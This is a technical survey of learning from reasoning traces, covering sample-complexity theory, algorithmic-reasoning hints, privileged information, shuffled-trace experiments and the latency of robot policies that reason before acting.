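The most convincing wrong rule matches the expert's trace and answer on about 73% of problems, since e^(−0.32) ≈ 0.73. If only answers are compared, the most convincing wrong rule matches on 95%. A demonstration with a trace therefore has at least about a 27% chance of eliminating any given wrong rule, while one without a trace may have only a 5% chance.

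In simulation, learners that picked at random among the rules matching their demonstrations needed roughly five times as many demonstrations without traces as with them, compared with a predicted ratio of about six. This result supports the predicted ratio more than the predicted counts of 37 demonstrations with traces and 236 without, which are enough in the worst case but may be more than necessary. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower limit of ln(1/δ)/I(ε) on the number of traced demonstrations needed. In this example, nine traced demonstrations would leave at least a 5% chance that some wrong rule still fits.

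The formula is of little direct use for a large neural network. Computing the information requires knowing the expert's rule and comparing it with every candidate. The estimates are also far too high. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so even with the same information of 0.32, the formula gives about 69 million demonstrations. Yang and colleagues' maze network learned from at most forty mazes because its design and training favour some rules over others, which the count of candidates does not reflect.

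### How much a trace can reveal

The saving was much larger for a *finite automaton*, a machine with a small number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a table gives its next state based on the current state and symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in one particular state. The answer is "accept" or "reject", and the trace lists the states the machine passed through.

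Altabaa and colleagues found that, for strings of ten symbols, the information was about 600 times the smallest error. Simulated learners needed between a hundred and a thousand times fewer demonstrations with traces. Each step of a trace shows one entry of the table, while the answer is a single bit that depends on many entries. Some wrong tables also change the answer for very few strings, so a learner without traces may need many demonstrations before one exposes the mistake. The gain rose quickly with string length because a longer run uses more of the table.

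When the researchers revealed only the first part of each trace, the gain grew with the length of that part but then levelled off, because the early steps had already revealed most of what distinguishes one machine from another. A trainer might save money by recording only the start of each trace, but only if the expert uses the same rule throughout. The maze program, for example, first spreads its marks and then follows them back to the robot, so the start of its trace doesn't show how the second phase works.

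If a trace contains the expert's answers to T independent problems, including the one that counts as the final answer, one demonstration with its trace teaches as much as T demonstrations without traces. In another of Altabaa and colleagues' examples, an automaton accepts any string containing the letters of a hidden word in order, with anything in between. The automaton changes state each time it finds the next letter, so the trace of a single accepted string reveals the whole word. If one string in ten is accepted, 29 random demonstrations have a 95% chance of including at least one accepted string.

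At one extreme, the trace is unrelated to the answer. Suppose each maze demonstration came with a log of the robot's battery voltage, and any rule for the voltage could go with any rule for the moves. A wrong rule for the moves could then be paired with a correct rule for the voltage, so the log would not help eliminate it. The information is the same as for answers alone, and the saving is zero. At the other extreme, the trace states the rule, as if the expert in the worked example printed its eight weights. No wrong candidate can match even one demonstration, so the information is infinite and one demonstration is enough.

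### When no candidate can reproduce the traces

The guarantee that traces never hurt holds only if some candidate fits both the answers and the traces. Altabaa and colleagues show that traces can hurt when there is no such candidate. Suppose every trace ends in a random serial number. No candidate can predict the number, so every candidate gets every trace wrong. A learner that picks the candidate with the fewest wrong traces then has no basis for choosing, even if one candidate gives the right answer every time. It would do better to ignore the traces and train only on the answers.

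For such cases, Altabaa and colleagues replace the information with a quantity g, defined over the candidates whose answer error is at least ε above the lowest that any candidate achieves. Among these candidates, g is the smallest amount by which the trace error exceeds the lowest possible trace error. The number of demonstrations needed is then proportional to 1/g², compared with 1/ε² for answers alone.

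Suppose ε is 0.05 and the other terms in the two bounds are equal. If every candidate with clearly worse answers also gets at least 20 percentage points more of the traces wrong, g is 0.20 and the bound is 16 times lower with traces than without. If one of these candidates gets only 1 percentage point more of the traces wrong, g is 0.01 and the bound is 25 times higher with traces. In the serial number example, g is zero and there is no guarantee.

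This analysis counts a trace as wrong if any part of it is wrong. The procedure cloning loss scores each step separately, so a learner could still learn from the steps before the serial number. That makes the worst case less likely in practice. But if a small network can't reproduce the expert's steps, fitting them as closely as possible may still lead it to a rule that gives worse answers than another rule it could have learned.

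### Does a longer trace require more demonstrations?

Joshi and colleagues model reasoning as a single rule applied T times, with each output added to the text the rule reads next, as in a language model. For a finite set of candidate rules, their bound on the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on T, with or without traces. For infinite sets with a finite VC dimension d, the number needed grows at most in proportion to dT when the learner trains on answers alone, and to d log T when it also trains on traces.

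The difference comes from how many intermediate texts the learner has to consider. With traces, m demonstrations contain mT steps, and the learner knows the text before each one. Without traces, the unseen steps could have produced up to 2^T different texts for each problem. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of these counts, so it contains log T with traces and T without them. Joshi and colleagues also show that some sets need this many answers. With a VC dimension of 10 and 1,000 steps, a learner with fewer than 5,000 answer-only demonstrations can have an 80% chance of getting at least a quarter of new problems wrong.

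The benefit depends on the expert using the same rule at every step. If the rule can differ between steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T even with traces, because the learner effectively has to learn each step separately. This favours encodings such as the maze snapshots, where the same small network handles every round.

In an April 2026 paper, Hanneke and colleagues removed the remaining log T. They proved that, for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, the number of demonstrations needed with traces doesn't depend on the length of the trace. Without traces, the number can grow at almost any rate from constant to proportional to T.

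One of their constructions shows how large the difference can be. The expert has a secret infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the sequence, the expert writes its next bit; otherwise, it writes 0. Suppose the sequence begins 0000 1011 and the expert writes four bits for each problem.

| Problem | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 | 1 |
| 00 | 0010 | 0 |
| 000 | 0101 | 1 |
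| 0000 | 1011 | 1 |

The four answers are the fifth to eighth bits of the sequence. Those bits could be anything, so knowing three doesn't help with the fourth. But the trace for 0000 contains all four. With T steps, there are T unrelated answers to learn, and one trace can supply them all. Hanneke and colleagues get slower growth by restricting where the secret sequence can contain a 1. If the 1s can appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or at a shifted copy of this pattern, the number of demonstrations needed without traces grows like the square root of T. They also prove that no single measure of a set of rules can both identify every case where the number grows more slowly than in proportion to T and give a useful limit on that growth.

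Their bound with traces has an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes this factor with a simple method for rules that write bits. The trainer draws random samples from the demonstrations, with repeats allowed, and trains one learner on each sample. At every step of a new problem, the learners vote on the next bit. The number of demonstrations needed is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, the same as for learning to write a single bit, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Li had reached the best possible bound slightly earlier, but with a method that is far too slow to run.

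Voting helps because the learners tend to make mistakes at different steps. One learner may be wrong at step 12 and another at step 80, while most are right at both. A single learner that fits all the demonstrations can still need a number of demonstrations that grows with log T. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the method uses 16 learners, so running each step takes 16 times the computation. A trainer can avoid this by training a single learner to copy the votes on additional problems, which don't need an expert's answers.

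These results are consistent with the earlier calculation that a learner with 99% accuracy at each step has only a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-step trace, because that calculation held the accuracy of each step fixed. A longer trace has more places to go wrong, but it also provides more training examples of the same rule, which can make each step more accurate. The theory assumes a learner that fits every training step perfectly and an expert whose next step depends only on the text so far. Traces from people often violate the second assumption, because people leave out steps and information that influenced them.

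### Experts that choose at random

A language model usually samples its next word from a probability distribution, so its trace shows only one of the ways it could have continued. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) extended the theory to experts that sample this way. Their learner must estimate the probability that the final bit is 1, and they measure its error with the same divergence used in on-policy distillation.

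If the learners with and without traces must reach exactly the same error, there is no general limit on how much traces can save. For any factor, however large, the researchers can construct a set of rules for which the saving is larger. But they tailor these sets to the chosen error, and a small change in the required accuracy can make the comparison very different. When they hold the learner with traces to an error smaller by a constant factor c, a limit appears:

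$$m_{\text{answers}}(\varepsilon) \le C\,\frac{T}{\varepsilon}\,\big(1 + m_{\text{traces}}(c\,\varepsilon)\big).$$

C is another constant. For 100-step traces and an error of 0.1, T/ε is 1,000, so the reasoning reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of at most about 1,000 times a constant. For some sets of rules, the saving is close to this limit.

The saving is smaller for a more natural kind of rule, in which a weighted sum of the last d bits sets the probability that the next bit is 1. For traces of d² steps, learning takes at most about d/ε demonstrations with traces and about d²/ε without them, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 50, this suggests a roughly fiftyfold saving.

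### Making the rule easier to find

Demonstrations can contain enough information to identify the expert's rule even when the learner has no practical way to find it. Reasoning traces can reduce both the number of demonstrations needed to identify the rule and the computation needed to find it, but these savings are separate and can differ greatly in size.

Suppose an expert looks at 100 switches and reports whether the number of switches that are on within some secret group is odd. This is a *parity* problem. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, and any wrong group gives the wrong answer for exactly half of the switch settings. With answers alone, the information is therefore ln 2, and the bound is

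$$\frac{100\ln 2 + \ln 20}{\ln 2} \approx 105.$$

So 105 random demonstrations are enough to identify one group out of 2¹⁰⁰, and if all the answers are correct, a computer can find it quickly by solving a set of equations. This method fails if some of the answers are wrong at random. Moderately more demonstrations are then enough to identify the group, but researchers generally assume that no fast method can find it. This is the *learning parity with noise* assumption.

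Suppose the expert also records, after each switch, whether the count so far is odd. The record changes only when a switch is on and belongs to the group, so the learner can tell which of the "on" switches belong, even if the final answer is wrong. Eleven random demonstrations give a 95% chance that every switch is on at least once. If the record contains occasional errors too, a few more demonstrations and a majority vote for each switch can correct them.

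The chain-of-thought information doesn't reflect the reduction from 105 demonstrations to 11. If a wrong group differs from the right one by a single switch, its trace is correct whenever that switch is off, which is half the time. So the information is ln 2 with or without traces, and the bound stays at 105. The bound treats every wrong group as if it were this hard to eliminate, but most differ from the right one at dozens of switches and would fail on the first demonstration. A low value therefore doesn't prove that traces are useless.

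Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that if the assumption about noisy parity holds, no algorithm can learn all of their weighted-sum rules from answers alone in *polynomial time*, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even if the learner needs only a fixed level of accuracy. With traces, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of the rules.

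Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap for rules like A and B, with real-numbered weights and a cut-off that can differ from zero. Each step of a trace gives a simple inequality. When rule A reads 10 and writes 1, the weight on the earlier bit must be at least zero. When it then reads 01 and writes 0, the weight on the latest bit must be negative. Standard linear programming software can find weights that satisfy thousands of such inequalities. A learner that sees only the answer lacks the rule's input at most steps, so it can't form these inequalities.

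Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from answers alone if certain simple circuits are hard to learn. That assumption would follow from several others, including that RSA encryption is hard to break and that some lattice problems are hard to solve. The results concern the hardest rules in each set, so a particular task may still be learnable from answers.

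The two savings separate most clearly when the learner gets one problem at a time. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) lets an opponent choose each problem and counts the learner's wrong answers. For the same threshold rules with a window of d bits, the best possible learner makes on the order of d² mistakes in the worst case, with or without traces, so traces save almost nothing statistically in this setting. But under the assumption about circuits, only a learner with traces can keep its mistakes to a reasonable number in polynomial time, and it makes at most about d² log d.

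When a policy trained without traces fails, the trainer can look for clues to the cause in how success on new problems changes as demonstrations are added. If success keeps rising, more data may be a substitute for traces. For example, the transformers that wrote maze plans without a search caught up when the training set was large. If success stays flat, the learner may be unable to find or represent the rule, and collecting more actions is unlikely to help. The addition network that gave plain answers, for example, levelled off at slightly over 85%.

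### Counting the full cost

These bounds count demonstrations, but a demonstration with a trace is longer and usually costs more to collect. In the worked example, 37 traces of 16 bits contain 592 bits of the expert's output, while 236 answers contain 236. If the learner must also read each eight-bit problem, the totals are 888 bits with traces and 2,124 without. Traces reduce the total here only because fewer demonstrations mean fewer problems to read. The automaton's 600-fold gain would outweigh its longer records whether or not the problems are counted, whereas Searchformer's tenfold saving in mazes came with training sequences 10 to 100 times as long.

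The same issue affects the choice between more and less detailed traces. In Lee and colleagues' addition experiments, the detailed trace needed half as many examples as the simplified one but more than twice as many tokens in total, 281,000 compared with 128,000. The detailed trace is therefore better when examples are scarce, but the simplified one takes less computation. Long traces require especially large amounts of computation in standard transformers, because each token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

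Recording traces lowers the total cost of collection if it raises the cost of each demonstration by a smaller factor than it reduces the number needed. In the worked example, the learner needs 236 ordinary demonstrations or 37 traced ones, so traces are worth recording if a traced demonstration costs less than about 6.4 times as much as an ordinary one. A program that already computes the steps can log them for almost nothing. A person who thinks aloud takes somewhat longer, and someone has to transcribe and check the recording. That could still cost much less than six times as much as recording only the actions, but people omit steps, so their traces may also save fewer demonstrations than a program's would.

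It isn't necessary to record a trace for every demonstration. Altabaa and colleagues extended their bound to datasets with γ answer-only demonstrations for each traced one. The number of traced demonstrations needed is

$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma\varepsilon + \mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}.$$

With ten ordinary demonstrations for every traced one, the worked example needs 15 traced and 150 ordinary demonstrations instead of 37 traced ones. This mix is cheaper if a traced demonstration costs more than about seven times as much as an ordinary one. At that price, 236 ordinary demonstrations alone would be cheaper still. In this formula, each demonstration of a given kind contributes a fixed amount, so it is always cheapest to buy only the kind that contributes more for its price. Mixing makes sense mainly when one kind is in limited supply, for example when a company has thousands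 of old recordings and can afford only a few hours of an expert's time.

For a real network, the trainer has to measure how many demonstrations the reasoning traces save. One way is to train on 10, 20, 40 and 80 demonstrations, with and without traces, and compare how many each version needs to reach the same success rate on new problems. The result applies only to that network, kind of trace and success rate. In the theory, at least, the ratio between the two numbers of demonstrations often changes with the accuracy required.

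## Diagnosing cases where recorded reasoning fails to help

Training on reasoning traces sometimes doesn't help, or makes the learner worse than one trained without them. The steps may suit the way the expert computes but not the way the learner does, depend on facts the learner can't see, or be too hard for a small learner. Even when traces help, the gain may have little to do with what the steps mean.

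### Steps that suit the expert but not the learner

Much of the evidence comes from *neural algorithmic reasoning*, a field that trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms. Its standard test, the CLRS benchmark, covers 30 algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. The benchmark represents every problem as a graph. In sorting, for example, each number is a node. Networks usually train on problems with 16 nodes, and the test problems have 64.

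The benchmark's traces are called *hints*. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023) lists the hints for depth-first search, which include the current node, a colour for each node (unvisited, in progress or finished) and a pointer from each node to the one before it on the search's path. At each step, the network predicts the next hints and takes these predictions as input to the following step. But it also carries a set of internal numbers from step to step and computes the final answer from those, so it can get the answer right without relying on the hints.

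In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) report results that contradict the expectation that hints help most on larger problems. That expectation is reasonable because the rule for a single step is the same at every size. They tested three networks that differ in how the nodes exchange information. The table shows average accuracy (in per cent) on the larger problems.

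| Network | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms where hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 51.0 | 60.0 | 8 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3 | 57.0 | 10 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.7 | 49.5 | 14 of 30 |

Some failures on larger problems are unrelated to hints, and a trainer should rule these out first. The benchmark labels each graph's nodes with evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, so the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph have labels only from 0 to 0.25. One network ran depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs but failed on those 16 nodes because of their narrower range of labels.

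Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, suggest why hints can hurt. Insertion sort moves one number at a time, while a network can update every node at once. When they trained a network to sort without hints, it found almost all of its final answer within the first few steps. A network trained with hints worked more sequentially, but the order it reached at each step had little connection to its final answer. It may have learned the hints and the answer as two unrelated tasks.

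Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also made the comparison fairer. The usual network without hints does less computation because it lacks the layers that turn its internal numbers into predicted hints and back again. They kept those layers without training them to match the hints, and accuracy improved noticeably.

Their best sorting network, which had no hints, scored 98.7%, compared with 95.2% for the previous best. But its training did use some knowledge of sorting. Any sorting method based on comparisons takes the same steps on two lists whose numbers are in the same relative order, so training pushed the network to treat such lists alike.

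More recent results vary widely between algorithms. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) trained a network that stores information about every pair of nodes. Hints improved its accuracy on six algorithms, lowered it on eight and made little difference on seven. On the other nine, training with hints ran out of memory. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Algorithm | With hints | Without hints |
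|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 75.1 |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7 | 86.1 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9 | 74.5 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 64.2 | 96.2 |
| Binary search | 24.7 | 94.5 |

Network depth confounds this comparison. Predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks with hints had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. Yu and colleagues warn that the results reflect these configurations and don't prove that hints are inherently harmful.

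Still, the pattern makes some sense, since four of the six algorithms that gained build their answer from solutions to smaller subproblems, and those partial results could be useful to almost any method. The hints for binary search mostly track pointers as they converge on a target, and a network that receives the whole list at once doesn't need that information. Even the gain on depth-first search may not hold in other tests. In a separate test on graphs with 160 nodes, the network scored 26.4% with hints and 60.6% without.

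### Testing whether the learner follows the steps

One warning sign is that the loss on the answer falls quickly while the loss on the trace hardly moves. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, saw this when they trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort. They then took the part of the network that produces the final answer and applied it after every step. If the network were following insertion sort, the list should have stayed unsorted until near the end.

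In a test on 64 lists of 16 numbers, real insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network's internal numbers gave a fully sorted list for 13 of them at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. The network had found a shortcut to the answer and was largely ignoring the hints. Training lasted only 1,000 updates, so the hint loss might have fallen later, but the early answers are hard to explain if the network was following the algorithm.

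One remedy is to remove the shortcut. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova designed a network that must put every node into one of a few states after each step, such as "visited" or "not visited", and can't carry any other internal numbers forward. It stores quantities such as distances separately and uses them only to choose between neighbours or to update other distances by simple operations such as addition.

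The researchers trained their network with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes. On all six problems tested, it was 100% accurate on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On the largest graphs, the PGN network running breadth-first search got 98.5% of the nodes right but never got a whole graph right. When the researchers removed the restriction to fixed states, their network did no better than the standard ones. When they kept the restriction but removed the hints, it never learned breadth-first search perfectly.

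These are the best results for hints, and they came from the same kind of trace that had lowered accuracy in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments. There were few enough states for the researchers to check every possible transition by hand, which let them guarantee a correct result on a graph of any size. The network gets some help, because the researchers tell it how many steps to run. The design also limits which algorithms it can follow, so it can't, for example, average the values of all of a node's neighbours in one step.

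Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. But they used a lot of knowledge about the algorithm to arrange the nodes in a chain, supply the result of every comparison and choose the states in advance. Even then, the network sorted no lists, not even lists of 16, until they also trained it to recognise when each number had reached its place. The network already had the information it needed for this, but didn't learn to use it from the other training signals.

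A trainer who sees the early-answer pattern may be able to accept the shortcut and do without the trace if the learner only needs to give good answers on problems of familiar size. If the learner must handle much larger problems, it is worth restricting the network so that each step has to pass through the recorded state.

### Facts the learner cannot see

*Privileged information* is any fact or tool the expert used but the learner won't have when it acts. When a learner copies a reasoning step that relies on such a fact, it learns to guess the fact.

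Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give an example with four doors. The first has a long code that never changes, and opening it earns 1 point. The other three need no code, but only one of them, chosen at random each time, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. A learner without that knowledge does best by learning the code and always earning 1 point.

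A learner that copies the expert's actions never tries the first door. It sees the expert open each of the others a third of the time, so it picks among them at random and earns an average of

$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}.$$

Recording the expert's reasoning doesn't help here. Suppose the expert writes "the good door is number 3", or whichever it is, in each trace before opening that door. The learner will write this sentence with a random number in it and then open the door it named. Its loss on the action is zero, because the trace determines the action, but its loss on the trace can't fall below ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however many demonstrations it gets. A trainer who looked only at the action loss would think training had gone perfectly.

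Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the one the learner ends up with the *imitation gap*. They prove that if the learner imitates as well as it possibly can, its policy is

$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(s) \mid \text{the learner sees } o\big].$$

The learner averages the expert's behaviour over situations that look the same to it. Asking the expert for corrections during training, as DAgger does, does not fix this, because the expert still bases its answers on a fact hidden from the learner.

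The average can be much worse than a sensible policy for someone who lacks the fact. In another of their examples, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. The learner steps left or right at random until it can see an end. A sensible policy would be to pick an end, walk towards it and turn round if the goal isn't there. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, the sensible policy takes 19 steps on average and the random one takes 91.

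### Learners that believe their own guesses

A further problem is that a learner that writes out its reasoning reads its own guess back as if it were a fact. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on these records correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

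Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. But in its training data, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was there. It therefore predicts

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1,$$

when the true probability is ½. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The model's own choice isn't evidence of anything. Ortega and colleagues show that the model should treat its own choices as *interventions*, which are changes made from outside and which carry no information about their usual causes. With the standard notation for an intervention, the prediction becomes

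$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(\text{box 1 opened})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same reasoning applies to a sentence in a trace. If the learner in the corridor writes "the goal is on the right" and keeps that sentence in memory, it will probably walk straight to the right-hand end, which is better than stepping at random. But half the time the goal won't be there, and no demonstration shows an expert discovering that it was wrong, so the learner may keep writing that the goal is on the right.

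In Ortega and colleagues' analysis, a model that treats its own actions as interventions can still learn from what happens next. If it opens a box and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box. They show that such a model converges on the expert's policy under broad conditions, though the calculation requires knowing which facts influenced which actions. A trainer can also teach this behaviour by scoring the model's own choices against what the expert would have done, instead of training the model to treat those choices as the expert's.

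### Finding and removing privileged steps

The simplest test is to train a separate network to predict each recorded step from exactly what the learner will see, including its memory, and measure the loss on new problems. If the loss on one step stays high as data increases, the trainer can add to the input a fact that the expert may have used but the learner cannot see. If the loss then drops sharply, the step depends on that fact. If it does not drop, the expert may be choosing at random, or the step may be hard to learn.

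Weihs and colleagues built a similar test into their training method, ADVISOR. An auxiliary network tries to predict the expert's action from the learner's view. Where it does well, the learner imitates the expert. Where it does badly, the learner instead learns from rewards. The loss is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s),$$

where w(s) is close to 1 if the auxiliary network can match the expert in state s, and close to 0 if it can't. In the doors example, the learner would stop copying the expert and could discover the code through trial and error. This method did better than imitation alone, rewards alone and fixed combinations of the two on a suite of 13 tasks.

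Reinforcement learning needs a reward and an environment in which the learner can practise. Without these, the trainer can limit what the expert sees. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, learners did better when their expert's view was closer to their own. An expert that doesn't know where the goal is has to search for it, and so shows the learner how to search.

Yang and colleagues' robot, which sweeps particles into bowls, avoided the problem even though its expert could read exact object positions from the simulator. The recorded step was the location of the pile's centre or of a bowl, and both are visible in the learner's camera image. The learner therefore only had to estimate a coordinate from the image, and a small error in the estimate moves the arms only slightly off target. If the script had chosen between the bowls by a weight that the camera couldn't show, the learner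 would have had to guess the bowl, just as the learner in the doors example has to guess the door.

### Learners too small for the expert's reasoning

A step can also be too hard for the learner even when it is fully visible. This may be why QwQ's traces helped Du and colleagues' largest model but did not clearly help the smaller ones, and why the small video model in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* got worse when it had to explain before answering.

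Small models can learn from recorded reasoning. Opedal and colleagues' small models learned to write logical proofs from traces that spelled out every step, with the help of reinforcement learning. But competition mathematics is harder to break into small steps, and a strong model's traces may skip steps that are easy for it. A small learner then has to fill in those steps without the knowledge that made them easy.

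A strong model's traces can be less useful because their steps are too large for the learner or because their style is unfamiliar. To find out which, a trainer can have a model from the learner's own family rewrite the same steps in its usual style. If the learner does well when trained on the rewritten traces, style was the problem. If it still fails, the steps are probably too large.

The trainer can also give the learner the expert's correct earlier steps and measure its loss on each next step to find where it goes wrong. A learner that is too small often has a high loss even on its training examples, whereas one that has memorised them has a low loss there and a high loss on new problems. Training a larger network on the same data helps to distinguish a learner that is too small from one that lacks the expert's privileged information. The larger network should do better on new problems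 if a step was too hard for the smaller one, but not if the step depends on a fact missing from both networks' inputs.

If the steps are too large, dividing them is usually the best remedy, as the detailed traces for addition did. A larger learner is another option. If neither is practical, the trainer can put the explanation after the answer or drop it, because training a learner on traces it can't reproduce may teach it a worse rule than training on answers alone.

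Sometimes the learner lacks memory instead. On a larger graph, depth-first search may have more unfinished nodes to return to, but a network's internal memory has a fixed size. Jürß and colleagues gave their network a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. They added a hint that indicates when the network should store its place and when it should return to it.

Jürß and colleagues also changed the existing hints. The CLRS versions describe every node at once, which gives the network enough information to choose its next step without using memory. A recursive program, by contrast, works with only the current node's details and stores the rest. They therefore made most of the hints describe only the current node, and stopped passing the network's internal numbers from one step to the next, so that it had to use the stack. Their networks did significantly better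 on larger graphs than standard ones.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The most surprising results come from training on traces that have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a 30-by-30 maze, a record of an A\* search in Searchformer's format and a correct path to the goal. For a second training set, they shuffled the search records between mazes, so each example kept its own maze and correct path but had the search from another maze with a different start and goal.

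The table shows how often each model found a valid path, in per cent. The path didn't have to be the shortest. The branching and long-corridor mazes have no loops, while the other two kinds can have them.

| Training mazes | Training text | Branching | Long corridors | Open caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Branching | Correct search, then path | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
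| Branching | Wrong maze's search, then path | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct search, then path | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Wrong maze's search, then path | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on searches raised accuracy greatly, but it made little difference whether each search matched its maze. In most of the tests, models trained on shuffled searches, which were paired with the wrong mazes, did better than models trained on the correct ones. The models trained on shuffled searches never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, so they must have found the path some other way. They may have benefited from the extra computation that comes with writing more text, or from the extra practice with walls and coordinates.

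Valmeekam and colleagues also tried shuffling only some of the searches. As the share of wrong searches rose, accuracy first fell and then recovered, eventually matching or exceeding that of the model trained on correct searches. They conclude that the traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct. One explanation is that a learner learns to ignore the content of its traces if they are always wrong, but can't tell when to rely on them if only some are. This might also explain why the model trained on correct searches did worse on mazes with random walls, since a model that relies on its search can be misled by its own errors, unlike one that ignores it.

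Similarly, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that when language models learn from long reasoning traces, the structure of the traces is critical, while the content of individual steps has little effect. Training on traces with wrong answers, or removing typical reasoning words, made little difference to performance. Du and colleagues found much the same. The shuffled searches are consistent with this, because each is a correctly structured search with the wrong content.

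### Did the learner acquire the expert's method?

These results weaken a common argument for chain-of-thought imitation, that a learner who improves after training on the expert's steps must have learned the expert's method. The models trained on shuffled searches improved just as much, and they can't have learned to solve mazes by running A\*.

The content of each reasoning step may matter less for a language model than for an untrained learner, because the language model may have learned the method in pretraining. But this can't explain the main results of Valmeekam and colleagues, whose transformers started from random weights.

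The meaning of the steps does matter in other experiments. Lee and colleagues found that random digits in the traces made addition slower to learn, and Wadhwa and colleagues found that scrambled explanations placed before the answer sharply lowered accuracy. But scrambling an explanation removes its structure as well as its meaning, so the latter result is also compatible with Li and colleagues' conclusion.

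The learner's design also affects whether it uses its reasoning. A transformer that writes a search and then a path still has access to the maze while writing the path, so it can produce the path without using the search. Yang and colleagues' maze learner reads its move directly from the last snapshot of its search, so shuffling the snapshots between mazes would have made the moves wrong. Since that learner reached 100% on new mazes, its search must have worked well enough to produce the right moves. The discrete networks are an even clearer case because the researchers checked every transition.

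The transformers trained on correct searches had learned something about A\*. On branching mazes, 97.7% of their successful paths followed a completely valid search, even though a single illegal line in a trace of thousands of tokens makes the whole search invalid. But their skill didn't extend to longer searches, as a real grasp of the algorithm should. In a separate experiment, a model trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Just over half of the successes in the longer group had a valid search. Drift in long traces may account for part of the decline.

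Rewarding the model for correct paths didn't bring it closer to the expert's method either. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct searches of random-wall mazes solved 89.1% of them, up from 56.2%, but the share of its successful paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Before claiming that a learner has acquired the expert's method, researchers should train a second learner on shuffled traces, which requires another training run but no new data. If both learners do equally well, the claim needs other evidence, such as success on much larger problems or proof that changing a reasoning step changes the action. They should shuffle all the traces, because shuffling only some can lower accuracy and make the correct ones look more valuable than they are.

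## Running the trained learner: speed, and what its reasoning reveals

A learner trained on reasoning can write out its reasoning before each action or, with the right training, go straight to the action. Skipping the reasoning saves time, which matters for a robot that needs several commands a second, but writing it out lets a person or a monitoring program check it before the robot moves.

### The cost of the delay

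*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compared the speeds of robot policies built on language models. On a consumer graphics card, a policy that reasoned before every action made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, while policies of the same design that didn't reason made 3 to 4. With optimised software on a data-centre chip, the reasoning policy made 1 to 1.2 decisions a second.

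Suppose a robot arm picks items off a moving belt and needs five commands a second. If the policy reasons before acting and each decision takes one second, it has to commit to five actions at a time and work out the next five while the arm carries out the current ones. The first of the five actions is based on a camera picture that is 1 second old, and the last on a picture that is 1.8 seconds old. Without reasoning, a decision takes about 0.29 seconds, so the policy can commit to two actions at a time and never uses a picture more than about half a second old. If the belt moves at 10 centimetres a second, an item can travel 18 centimetres after the reasoning policy last saw it, compared with about 5 centimetres for the other policy.

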